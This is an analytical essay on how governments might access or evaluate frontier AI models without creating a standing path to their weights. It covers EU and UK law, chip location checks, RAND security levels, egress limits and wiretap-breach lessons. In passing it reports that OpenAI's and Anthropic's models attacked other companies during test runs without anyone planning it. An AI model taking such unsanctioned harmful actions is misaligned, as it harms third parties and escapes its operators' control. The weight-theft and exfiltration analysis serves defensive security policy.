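Recent incidents and warnings have strengthened the case for outside testing of AI models, but they don't establish that a government needs a copy of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit that their software attacked other companies during test runs without anyone planning it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said in October that the risks were still mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that powerful models might later help someone develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists.

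Governments may also want to check how well a company protects its weights. The company has a commercial reason to say the weights are safe, and carriers' assurances about their own security before Salt Typhoon were unreliable. Inspectors can examine door controls, staff accounts, network settings and logs without reading the weights. But they will learn where the defences are weak, so their notes need protection too.

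The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how little officials know about where chips go after they leave the exporter. Officials need to know where the chips are to enforce the rules, but they don't need to know which models run on them.

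Future agreements between countries might require more access. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Inspectors might count chips or check how they had been used. No treaty in force sets such a limit, so nobody yet knows how much access inspectors would need or whether rivals would allow it.

### The EU's evaluation power

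The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it issued its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety testing, monitoring and how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data.

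The Commission did not initially name the recipients. Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. A company that breaks the rules, for instance by protecting its models poorly, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

These requests let officials obtain documents without giving them a login to any system. But a full answer about security could describe where a company keeps its weights and how it protects them. The Commission could hold such answers from several companies, much as the FBI's surveillance network held information from many carriers, and someone who stole them would have useful information about each company's security.

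If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fines. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

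Article 92 does not mention weights. The rules for applying it do, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission may ask for:

- queries through an API, or internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
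- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so it might struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights if it only wants to know whether a model answers dangerous questions. The company must not impose technical constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. The regulation does not settle whether an egress limit is such a constraint, but a developer could argue that it is not, since evaluators can run most tests without moving the weights.

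The regulation sets a deadline for providing access but no general date for ending it, so the Commission would have to include an end date in each decision. The regulation does not require a permanent connection, but a company that expects several evaluations might build a permanent interface to avoid setting one up each time.

The most unusual provision lets the Commission require the company to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft had also mentioned removing such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

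If a company can read the evaluators' questions, it can train the model to answer them well, and the evaluation then measures very little. The Commission therefore has a sensible reason to order the company to stop keeping logs. But logs also show whether somebody has stolen an evaluator's password. The intruders in Athens had to alter the switch's software to make it accept commands without recording them, whereas an order from the Commission can stop the recording without any tampering. The Commission could limit the danger by hiding only the content of its questions and letting the company keep records of logins and data transfers. The words "to the extent necessary" allow that approach and arguably favour it.

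Independent experts may carry out evaluations for the Commission. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have information-security protocols, and it may dismiss one who fails to maintain adequate protection. The regulation does not set a specific security standard, such as the ability to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Companies may formally object to an expert's qualifications or independence, but the regulation has no equivalent procedure for objections about security.

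The regulation gives companies some help against forged requests. Digital documents sent to or from the Commission must carry a qualified electronic signature, a type that EU law regulates. If the Commission signs its access decisions this way, a company can check the signature as well as the sender's email address, as with Farber's proposed electronic warrants. But while the regulation specifies that a document sent to the Commission without a verifiable signature counts as undelivered, it doesn't specify this for documents the Commission sends.

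The Commission is also preparing its own secure test environments and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology site Heise. The Commission gave no details. The weights can stay on the company's servers if the test environments query the model there, but loading them onto the Commission's computers would create a second place from which a thief could steal the whole model.

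### Could a British notice reach the weights?

A technical capability notice, such as the one Britain reportedly gave Apple, is designed to create a standing means of access. Like CALEA, it does not itself authorise anyone to take data. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also allows a notice to apply to companies and equipment outside the United Kingdom.

A notice could reach weights only if the AI company counted as a telecommunications operator. The Home Office's *Notices Regime Draft Code of Practice* (2025) calls the relevant definitions "intentionally broad". They cover services that help people create, manage or store communications, and the draft code gives cloud services as an example. The act also treats signals between a person and a thing as communications. A company whose chatbot receives and stores users' messages could therefore qualify, as could a data centre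 that provides cloud services. The case is weaker for a facility used only to train models, because it has no outside users.

The *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exclude companies that provide telecommunications only as part of financial services. The definition contains no similar exclusion for AI or cloud companies. The draft code exempts services with fewer than 10,000 users from notices about interception or equipment interference, but the best-known chatbots have far more users.

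The weights would also have to be something a warrant can obtain. An interception warrant is poorly suited to this, because weights stored on a server are not messages between users. A warrant for equipment interference, the legal term for official hacking, is better suited. Section 99 of the act, *Warrants under this Part*, lets such a warrant seek communications, equipment data or "any other information". The 2018 regulations use the same phrase to describe the capability a notice may require an operator to maintain. They can also require the operator to be able to remove encryption it has applied, where reasonably practicable. Read literally, that could include the encryption on stored weights.

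The wording therefore does not rule out a notice that covers weights, but the government would have to justify it as proportionate to its aim and necessary to secure help that the operator may have to give under a warrant. Under the draft code, notices are expected mostly for companies that receive warrants repeatedly. Police might often want a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, but they would rarely need the model's weights to investigate him, so a notice about users' conversations is much more plausible. An intruder who exploited the access created by such a notice could still get close to the weights, because the servers that process the conversations also load the model.

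Under Britain's 2018 regulations, a notice can require an operator to make its equipment-interference capability auditable, so that someone can check that the information obtained matches the warrant. The draft code adds security controls on buildings, computers, staff and procedures. On paper, those controls are stricter than CALEA's reliance on employees, and the audit requirement contrasts with the EU's power to have logging disabled. But the government and the operator agree the arrangements in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

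### Audits and voluntary pledges

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Audits can provide outside scrutiny without giving the government its own technical access. An auditor checking whether a company follows its safety plan can read records, interview staff and watch demonstrations. Most of that work does not require a copy of the weights, although an auditor testing the model will need to query it.

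In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host third-party evaluators inside their organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators would not necessarily work for a government. Their usefulness would depend on what each company let them see and whether they could publish criticism. If they received ordinary staff accounts, intruders would have more accounts to steal.

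On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". It is more a promise of self-supervision than a form of government access.

The table compares these measures with the proposed location checks on AI chips.

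| Measure | Binding? | What it reaches | Standing or on request? | Who holds the credentials? | Sensitive records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests | Yes | Documents | On request | Nobody, since the company sends the answers | Descriptions of security and testing |
| EU evaluations under Article 92 | Yes | Model queries, source code, weights and hosting systems | On request | Commission staff or appointed experts | Test results and any copies of code or weights |
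| UK technical capability notices | Yes, once given | Data that warrants can seek, arguably including weights | Standing | The operator, or an agency if the design gives it a login | Warrants and details of the capability |
| Illinois audit law | Yes | Evidence for the audit | At each audit | The auditor, if the work requires a login | Audit findings and supporting evidence |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | No | Whatever the company agrees to show | Continuing presence | The evaluators, if the company issues accounts | Findings about models and safeguards |
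| White House accord | No | Internal controls | Set by the companies' arrangements | The external auditor, if the work requires a login | Audit findings |
| US chip location proposals | Only if enacted | Chips and their location | Standing | Each chip holds a key, and a verifier runs the checks | Locations and owners of chips |

### Location checks and kill switches in chips

The chip proposals would require a feature inside the machines that process model weights, without giving a government the weights themselves. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill requiring chip makers to track exported chips and requiring chips not to start without a proper export licence. The second requirement is a kind of kill switch, while the first would only report a chip's location.

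The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month and Foster co-sponsored in the House, would require less. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The department would also study other security mechanisms and could require them later. The bill did not require a kill switch, but opponents could reasonably worry that the study would lead to one. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

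On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that US experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it a reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's, but Foster's proposal had given the regulator's suspicion some basis.

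Nvidia gave its fullest reply five days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and other important equipment, so a stolen shutdown command could do harm far outside AI. Reber distinguished kill switches from the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

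The argument against a kill switch that works without the customer's consent is strong, because anyone who obtained the means to send valid shutdown commands could disable many data centres at once. Nvidia, like Apple, already guards keys that authenticate its software, but customers can test or postpone an update. A compulsory shutdown command is different because it is useful only if customers cannot refuse it.

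Reber also cited the Clipper chip, the encryption plan that Farber discussed in 1994, but it is weaker evidence than he suggested. Its best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze found that year, let users encrypt their communications while blocking the government's means of reading them. The flaw did not let intruders use the government's access, so it shows only that a mandated mechanism can fail to work as intended, which is also a problem for location checks.

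Supporters of location checks replied that a chip can prove roughly where it is without accepting commands from outside. In one design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's greatest possible distance is

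$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,(t-p)}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the shortest time the chip needs to produce the signature. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes at least 2, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. With the server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance would normally be smaller.

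Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer. A smuggler therefore cannot pass the check by relaying messages from China through a computer in Singapore. But he could pass it if he extracted the chip's secret key and used it on a machine near the server. A slow reply could come from a congested network or a smuggled chip, so the server would need to repeat the check before anyone accused the owner.

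Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a location-verification feature that customers could choose to install. It used the chips' existing security functions and the delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software could report information but not control a chip remotely. This makes it hard to argue that every location check needs a kill switch, but officials would learn little from an optional tool about smugglers, who can decline to install it.

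A compulsory check would close that gap, but the government would still have limited means of enforcement. If a chip stopped responding, officials could question the buyer, inspect the site or refuse future licences, but the chip would keep working. Foster's original plan would have prevented such a chip from starting. Chinese buyers have the opposite concern, that a feature sold as a location check could also do other things. Publishing the software would let them examine part of the system, but they would still have to trust the hardware.

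## How far the telephone cases apply to model weights

The telephone cases are most relevant to government access that would let someone read or copy the weights. They are less relevant where an official can only query the model, because paying customers already do that through an API. Their relevance also depends on how AI companies protect their weights and on how stealing a model differs from tapping a phone.

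### RAND's security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop. From SL3 upwards, a company also needs several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

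| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | Rules relevant to government access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Keep a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Not specified | Log all sensitive interactions and monitor copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Give no third-party service access to the weights |
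| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Never let third parties reach the weights, and cap outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Keep no alternative way to recover keys |

Some of these rules conflict with powers governments now have. A company that followed the SL4 rule literally could not let an expert appointed by the European Commission inspect its weights. If the Commission ordered the company to disable logging, it might not even meet SL1. RAND offers the levels as a guide, not a standard, so a company could make an exception for a regulator. But that would drop a measure that RAND considers part of the minimum for stopping state hackers.

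The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Two publications have since updated that judgement. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could build an SL5 facility for running trained models today, using proven technology. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a design, and RAND urges others to begin prototyping it.

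The other is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI laboratories and government partners. It adds to the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. The first version focuses on requirements for things companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

### What carries over

Vodafone's switches contained an interception function that the company did not use and hardly anyone there monitored. AI companies may have something similar. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations sometimes keep "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass the normal controls in an emergency or to comply with the law. They may work in the legal department or in law enforcement, and may have access to every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses so many defences and because some departments that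 hold it know little about technology.

A standing access path for a government would be of this kind. Officials might use it only a few times a year, so the company's staff would have little practice in telling genuine sessions from false ones. But rare use also means the company can treat every session as an alarm and telephone the agency to check. That works only if the company can see that a session has started, which is another reason to keep login records even when a regulator wants its questions kept secret.

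Vodafone depended on its vendor, Ericsson, to find the rogue code in its switches. AI companies similarly depend on chip makers, cloud providers and a great deal of free software written by outsiders. In December 2022, someone slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and the package extracted data from the machines that installed it. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because each depends on so many other packages.

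Telephone switches and AI software are hard to check for somewhat different reasons. Prevelakis and Spinellis write that switches are hard to check partly because manufacturers keep adding features while leaving the old code in place, some of it 20 or 30 years old. AI software is much younger, but its developers work quickly and often build on components that nobody has audited. A government interface would add software to review, and probably another supplier.

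Intruders can also move from ordinary networks into sensitive ones, as Salt Typhoon did at two carriers. Nextgov/FCW quotes a person with knowledge of the hacks who said the intruders were "not locked into a single playbook", so blocking one known route would not have been enough. RAND gives the example of intruders who broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its connection to enter the network of the retailer Target. Intruders could use an evaluator's connection in the same way if it led to a network from which they could reach the weights.

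Keeping the weights on a separate network would help, but such networks can still connect to the internet by accident. Many secret US government networks run automatic tests to check that they cannot communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication still occurred about 300 times a year.

The government agency requesting access would also be vulnerable. The intruder in the FBI's surveillance network could reach data that carriers had supplied without breaking into a carrier. Similarly, someone who stole the weights from a regulator's computers would not have to defeat the developer's security. RAND warns that outside auditors may have privileged accounts on a company's internal network, which an attacker could use to get further into it. It also cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which intruders used a subcontractor's stolen credentials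 to obtain tens of millions of background-check records.

Past leaks provide some direct evidence about weights. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Meta's language model leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers, and a model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in 2024 after the company had given it to early customers. Both leaks came through recipients, but the developers had handed out those copies fairly freely, so the leaks are poor evidence of what would happen to a closely guarded government copy.

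### What is different about weights

An interception system exists to send data to the police, and a carrier that blocked all outgoing data would cut them off. Copies of calls leave the network every day, so an unauthorised copy can pass for an authorised one.

An AI company rarely needs to send a complete set of weights anywhere. Its customers need only the model's answers, and most of its researchers can work through software that never shows them the full file. Large outgoing transfers are therefore unusual, and the company can investigate each one. Exceptions may occur when the company copies a model to a new data centre or lets a customer run it on the customer's own machines. A government that took copies for its own test laboratory would add another exception that a thief could imitate.

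This difference is therefore partly up to lawmakers. Ericsson's intercept function gave the Athens intruders a ready-made way to copy calls. A law requiring developers to be able to deliver their weights on demand would create a ready-made way to copy models. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers only to answer an evaluator's queries.

Query-only access still carries some risk. RAND cites researchers who extracted one component of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API. Its experts' views on extracting a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A government evaluator might also get more detailed output than a customer, which would give an intruder on the same connection more information to use in an extraction attempt.

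A wiretap target list is small and changes as courts approve new taps, so a spy who wants to stay informed has to keep returning to it, which gives the carrier more chances to catch him. Model weights are one large file that stays the same once training ends, and a thief needs to copy them only once. A monthly reconciliation audit would therefore come too late, and the company would have to notice the transfer while it was happening.

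A stolen model also keeps its value for a different length of time. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thief pays only the running cost. A commercial rival would lose interest in the copy once better models were available, and the weights would no longer need protection if the developer published them.

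A stolen model remains just as capable of helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon after a newer model is released. It becomes less dangerous only as defences against that kind of attack improve. A stolen list of wiretap targets usually goes out of date faster, because taps end and spies go home, although an informant named on it may remain in danger for life.

AI companies have far fewer places to defend than the carriers, which is a clear advantage. Five US landline companies alone told government auditors in 2006 that they had 5,420 switches. RAND's SL3 calls for storing weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. AI companies are also still building data centres, so they can design in protection that carriers had to add to old equipment.

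That advantage will shrink if companies leave security until after they build, because some measures in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* affect how the building is constructed. Having few sites also helps the attacker, because a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on them.

### Example 1: how long a theft takes

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, copying the file takes

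$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. Suppose that a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 8 bits each, they fill 1.05 terabytes (TB). The table compares this with a target list of 1 megabyte (MB), which is room for tens of thousands of telephone numbers.

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 13 kilobits per second |
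|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits each | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 97 days | 20 years |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 0.53 TB | 1.2 hours | 49 days | 10 years |
| Target list | 1 MB | Less than 0.01 seconds | 8 seconds | 10 minutes |

The last column is based on an SL4 measure. RAND suggests, as an example, hardware that lets out no more than 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For this model, that limit averages about 13 kilobits per second.

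The table includes a 4-bit row because a thief can round off each weight and still have a model that works reasonably well. RAND therefore advises companies to assume 4-bit weights when they set a limit. It also advises them to leave a wide margin by treating the model as at most a tenth of its actual size, because part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. At a tenth of its size, the model would take about 10 days to steal at 1 megabit per second and two years at 13 kilobits per second.

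A limit of 1 megabit per second would not have been enough in Athens, where the intruders tapped calls for almost seven months before Vodafone removed their software. At that rate, they could have copied the whole 8-bit model twice in that time. An egress limit gives the company more time to notice a theft, but this helps only if somebody is looking for one.

Egress limits protect weights much better than they protect small secrets. Even under the strictest limit in the table, an intruder could send out the target list in 10 minutes and an encryption key in a fraction of a second. If he already had an encrypted backup of the weights, he would need only the key. Reports on a company's security, of the kind regulators now request, are also small enough to send out quickly.

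*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five-level framework to the methods that companies use to build better models. The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal these methods and considers them harder to protect than weights, because knowledge of them is spread across an organisation. An engineer can memorise an idea and leave with it, and so could an official who inspects a training facility, even without access to the weights.

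Egress limits also restrict legitimate use. If a token is about four bytes, a limit of 13 kilobits per second allows roughly 400 tokens per second, enough for perhaps a dozen people reading answers at once. A company could serve more customers by running many machines, each with its own limit. But an intruder who controlled 100 of them could take a different part of the model from each and copy all of it in 73 days instead of 20 years. This helps explain why the experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, and others ineffective and very disruptive. The case for a strict limit is strongest where a company stores or studies a model without serving the public.

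### Example 2: what an access path adds to the risk

Let *p* be the chance that someone breaks into an AI company's network in a given year, and *q* the chance that the intruder then reaches the weights. The yearly risk that an intruder reaches the weights is *p* × *q*.

Suppose both figures are 10 percent, so the risk is 1 percent a year. Now suppose the company installs an access path for the government, which gives intruders already in the network another way to reach the weights and raises *q* to 30 percent. The risk rises to 3 percent a year. If nothing else changed, the chance of at least one such breach in ten years would rise from about 10 percent to 26 percent.

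These inputs are invented, and no public data establish either one. The calculation shows that a path can triple the risk even if nobody uses it to enter the network. If intruders could also enter through the government's end, *p* would rise too. If it rose to 15 percent, the yearly risk would be 4.5 percent.

Supporters of access can fairly reply that inspection may make a company safer. Officials might find weak passwords or missing patches in its network and insist on repairs, which would lower *p*. If *q* has risen to 30 percent, repairs would have to cut *p* from 10 percent to about 3.3 percent to return the risk to its original level. If the officials used a narrower path that raised *q* only to 11 percent, cutting *p* to 9.1 percent would be enough. The argument that inspection offsets the risk it adds is therefore much easier to defend when the inspectors cannot reach the weights.

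The closest thing to public data is a RAND table in which experts score each type of attack from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). One type is "organizationally approved access", in which a company's leaders let the outsider in. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool that the FBI once used to tap internet traffic. The experts gave this type of attack a 5 for the most capable states and a 3 for leading state hackers in general.

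Those scores cannot replace the invented inputs. They are for a target with only SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it helps the thief at all, even if several more steps are needed to get the weights. They are also rough averages of opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers.

### AI-assisted intrusion

RAND made its estimates in 2024 and warned that some could change substantially. One reason is that AI models can now do part of an attacker's work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects them to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources than a state. If that happens, a criminal group might carry out operations that RAND expected only from governments, and a company with SL3 security would be less safe than the label suggests.

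In 2024 RAND wrote that language models were already automating spearphishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to particular people. During test runs, OpenAI's and Anthropic's software attacked other companies, which suggests that models can now do more than write messages. But those incidents do not show how often a model could break into a company that defends its weights well.

A thief who removed a stolen model's safeguards could use the model to help with the next theft. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It is unclear which side will gain more, but the frequency of past break-ins has become a less reliable guide to the frequency of future ones.

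### The unknown failure rate

A defender of mandated access could object that the telephone cases prove very little. Many countries require interception capability, and thousands of switches have it, but only a few breaches are publicly known. These systems may nearly always work, and critics may remember only the failures.

The objection is right that a list of failures is not a failure rate. To estimate a rate, one needs the number of known breaches *k*, the number of carriers *N*, the number of years *T* and the share of breaches that become known, *d*:

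$$\text{breaches per carrier per year} = \frac{k}{N \times T \times d}$$

Even *k* is uncertain, because US officials have not said how many carriers' wiretap systems Salt Typhoon reached. The FCC did not know the number of US carriers in 2006, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say much about *d*.

The estimated breach rate depends heavily on what share of breaches become known. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were five known breaches among 1,000 carriers over 20 years. The rate would be 0.025 percent per carrier per year if every breach became known, but 0.5 percent if only one in 20 did.

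Now suppose that foreign spies targeted only the 20 largest carriers, and that all five breaches happened there. The rate for those 20 would be 1.25 percent a year if every breach became known, and 25 percent if only one in 20 did. The same five breaches are thus consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. The rate for the large carriers is more relevant to AI companies, because a foreign state would also deliberately target a company with a leading model.

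There is some reason to think *d* is low. Vodafone discovered its intruders because they botched an update, and the US carriers apparently learned of theirs from Microsoft. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it fits how the known cases came to light. RAND concludes that counting only detected operations underestimates how common advanced attacks are.

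The public record is also incomplete in a way that favours the critics. Carriers do not announce failed attempts to break into their wiretap systems, so nearly all the cases people study are successful intrusions. These cases are good evidence of how interception systems fail, for example when an intruder can switch off the log, but not of how often they fail.

Some decisions do not depend on how often such intrusions happen. An engineer who learns that intruders can switch off a log should protect the log, whether this happens every year or once in 20 years. Whether to require an access path at all is harder to decide without a rate, because the decision requires weighing the added risk against what the government would learn.

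AI companies could learn something about *q* before a theft happens. RAND's SL4 measures include placing software beside the weights that keeps trying to send itself to the internet, and having a team attempt a theft by hand. A company could run these tests with and without a government connection and compare how often the attempts succeed. The testers would probably miss some routes that a foreign intelligence service would find, so similar success rates would not prove that the connection was safe, but a higher rate with the connection would be a strong reason not to install it.

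## Ways to give a government access without a standing path to the weights

A government can learn a lot about a model without any route to its weights. The table lists six forms of access, from least to most exposed. The third column assumes an intruder has taken over the whole access route, for example by stealing an official's password.

| Form of access | What the government can learn | What an intruder would get | Cost to the developer |
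|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | What the developer has tested and how it says it protects the weights | The documents, including any account of weak points | Staff time |
| Queries through a logged interface | What the model can do, with or without its safeguards | Use of the model until someone closes the account | Computing time, and a version without safeguards to protect |
| Evaluators working on site | How staff train, test and guard the model | Whatever the evaluators' passes and accounts open | Supervision, and the risk that evaluators take secrets to rivals |
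| Inspection of the weights inside the developer's secure environment | Hidden abilities and the model's internal calculations | The ability to run tests on the weights, and a copy if the exit controls also fail | Engineers and chips for a separate environment |
| Remote administrator account | Almost anything on the system, at any hour | The same, plus the ability to copy the weights and erase logs | Little to set up, but constant monitoring |
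| Copy held by the state | Anything the state's own experts can find | The whole model, permanently | Loss of control over the copy's security |

With written evidence alone, the government depends on what the developer reports. Querying the model lets officials check some of it. But even a thousand harmless answers do not prove that the next one would be harmless, and evaluators often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

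If the interface also returns the probability the model assigned to each word, evaluators can measure the model's abilities more precisely, but an intruder can extract more of its design.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, where the developer keeps control of the weights. They think international inspections are not yet feasible, because states may see foreign inspectors as spies and no global body oversees AI. These objections are weaker when a regulator inspects a company in its own country.

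The risk from on-site work depends on the evaluators' login accounts. Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion included having the AI companies' staff watch evaluators at work. An observer might stop an evaluator from leaking secrets, but not an intruder who has stolen the evaluator's login. If that login also works from outside the building, it carries much of the risk of a remote account.

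Some tests require access to the weights, but evaluators don't need their own copy. They can retrain a model or examine its internal calculations on the developer's machines, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. The developer could provide this in a clean room, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information.

A remote administrator account is much harder to defend. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies seven security risks of outside evaluation. Two of them, stolen credentials and access that stays active after its authorised period, make the others worse. The report's example of stolen credentials is a 2025 attack in which intruders took login tokens from a chatbot connected to many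 companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. The framework does not cover regulators or police, but a login stolen from either would work the same way.

The one real advantage of a state copy is that the developer cannot withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. But a government can prevent such refusals without keeping a copy, by making cooperation compulsory, as the EU has done.

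### Seven controls

The telephone cases suggest seven controls for whichever form a government chooses:

- Build the access only after someone authorises it, and remove it afterwards. Vodafone had interception software that it did not use, and the Athens intruders used it instead. Blaze's proposal to keep such functions off by default is a weaker version of this control.
- Require two organisations to approve each session, using separate staff and computers. At one US carrier, intruders needed only a single administrator account to reach more than 100,000 routers.
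- Leave no route from the ordinary management network. At two US carriers, the Salt Typhoon intruders explored other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system.
- Keep the log where the people using the access cannot alter it. In Athens, six spaces after a command were enough to turn logging off.
- Have outsiders try to break the system before its first use, and postpone the access if they succeed. The FCC never required such tests for the CALEA switches in the public network.
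- Protect the requesting side to the same standard as the developer. The intruder in the FBI's surveillance network reached data from carriers without having to break into their wiretap systems.
- Decide in advance who may shut down a compromised system and who must first copy its memory and logs. Vodafone removed the rogue software before the police could trace the shadow phones, and later destroyed the visitor book.

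The first control is probably the most valuable, because it leaves no standing path to guard. It is also the slowest, since engineers have to rebuild the access for each request.

If the developer is one of the two organisations whose approval is required, it could veto its own inspection. Its approval should therefore cover only whether the request is genuine and the method is safe, and a court should decide whether the test is justified.

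### A log that its keeper cannot read

Whoever stores the log might be dishonest or hacked. *Accountable Wiretapping* (Bates, Butler and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed for this situation. It leaves the carrier's wiretap equipment in place and adds two parts. The Encryptor, a computer at the carrier, receives a copy of what the equipment sends to the police. It encrypts and signs each record, then passes it to the Log, a storage service outside the carrier.

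The design does not rely on the Log being honest. It also allows for a suspect who floods the signalling channel and for an employee who starts a tap without an order. But it requires trust in the court, the officials who count the taps and the Encryptor. It also assumes that the carrier as a company is honest and that every tap's output passes through the Encryptor.

Suppose that a suspect makes a call. The Encryptor notes the time *t* and gives the event *e* the next number *n* in that tap's sequence. It then builds the record

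$$M = t \,\|\, E_r\big(e \,\|\, n \,\|\, h(e \,\|\, n)\big) \,\|\, B,$$

where ‖ means "followed by", *E<sub>r</sub>* is encryption with a key *r* that belongs to this tap alone, *h* is a checksum and *B* is a block of encrypted counters. The Encryptor signs the record with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a change.

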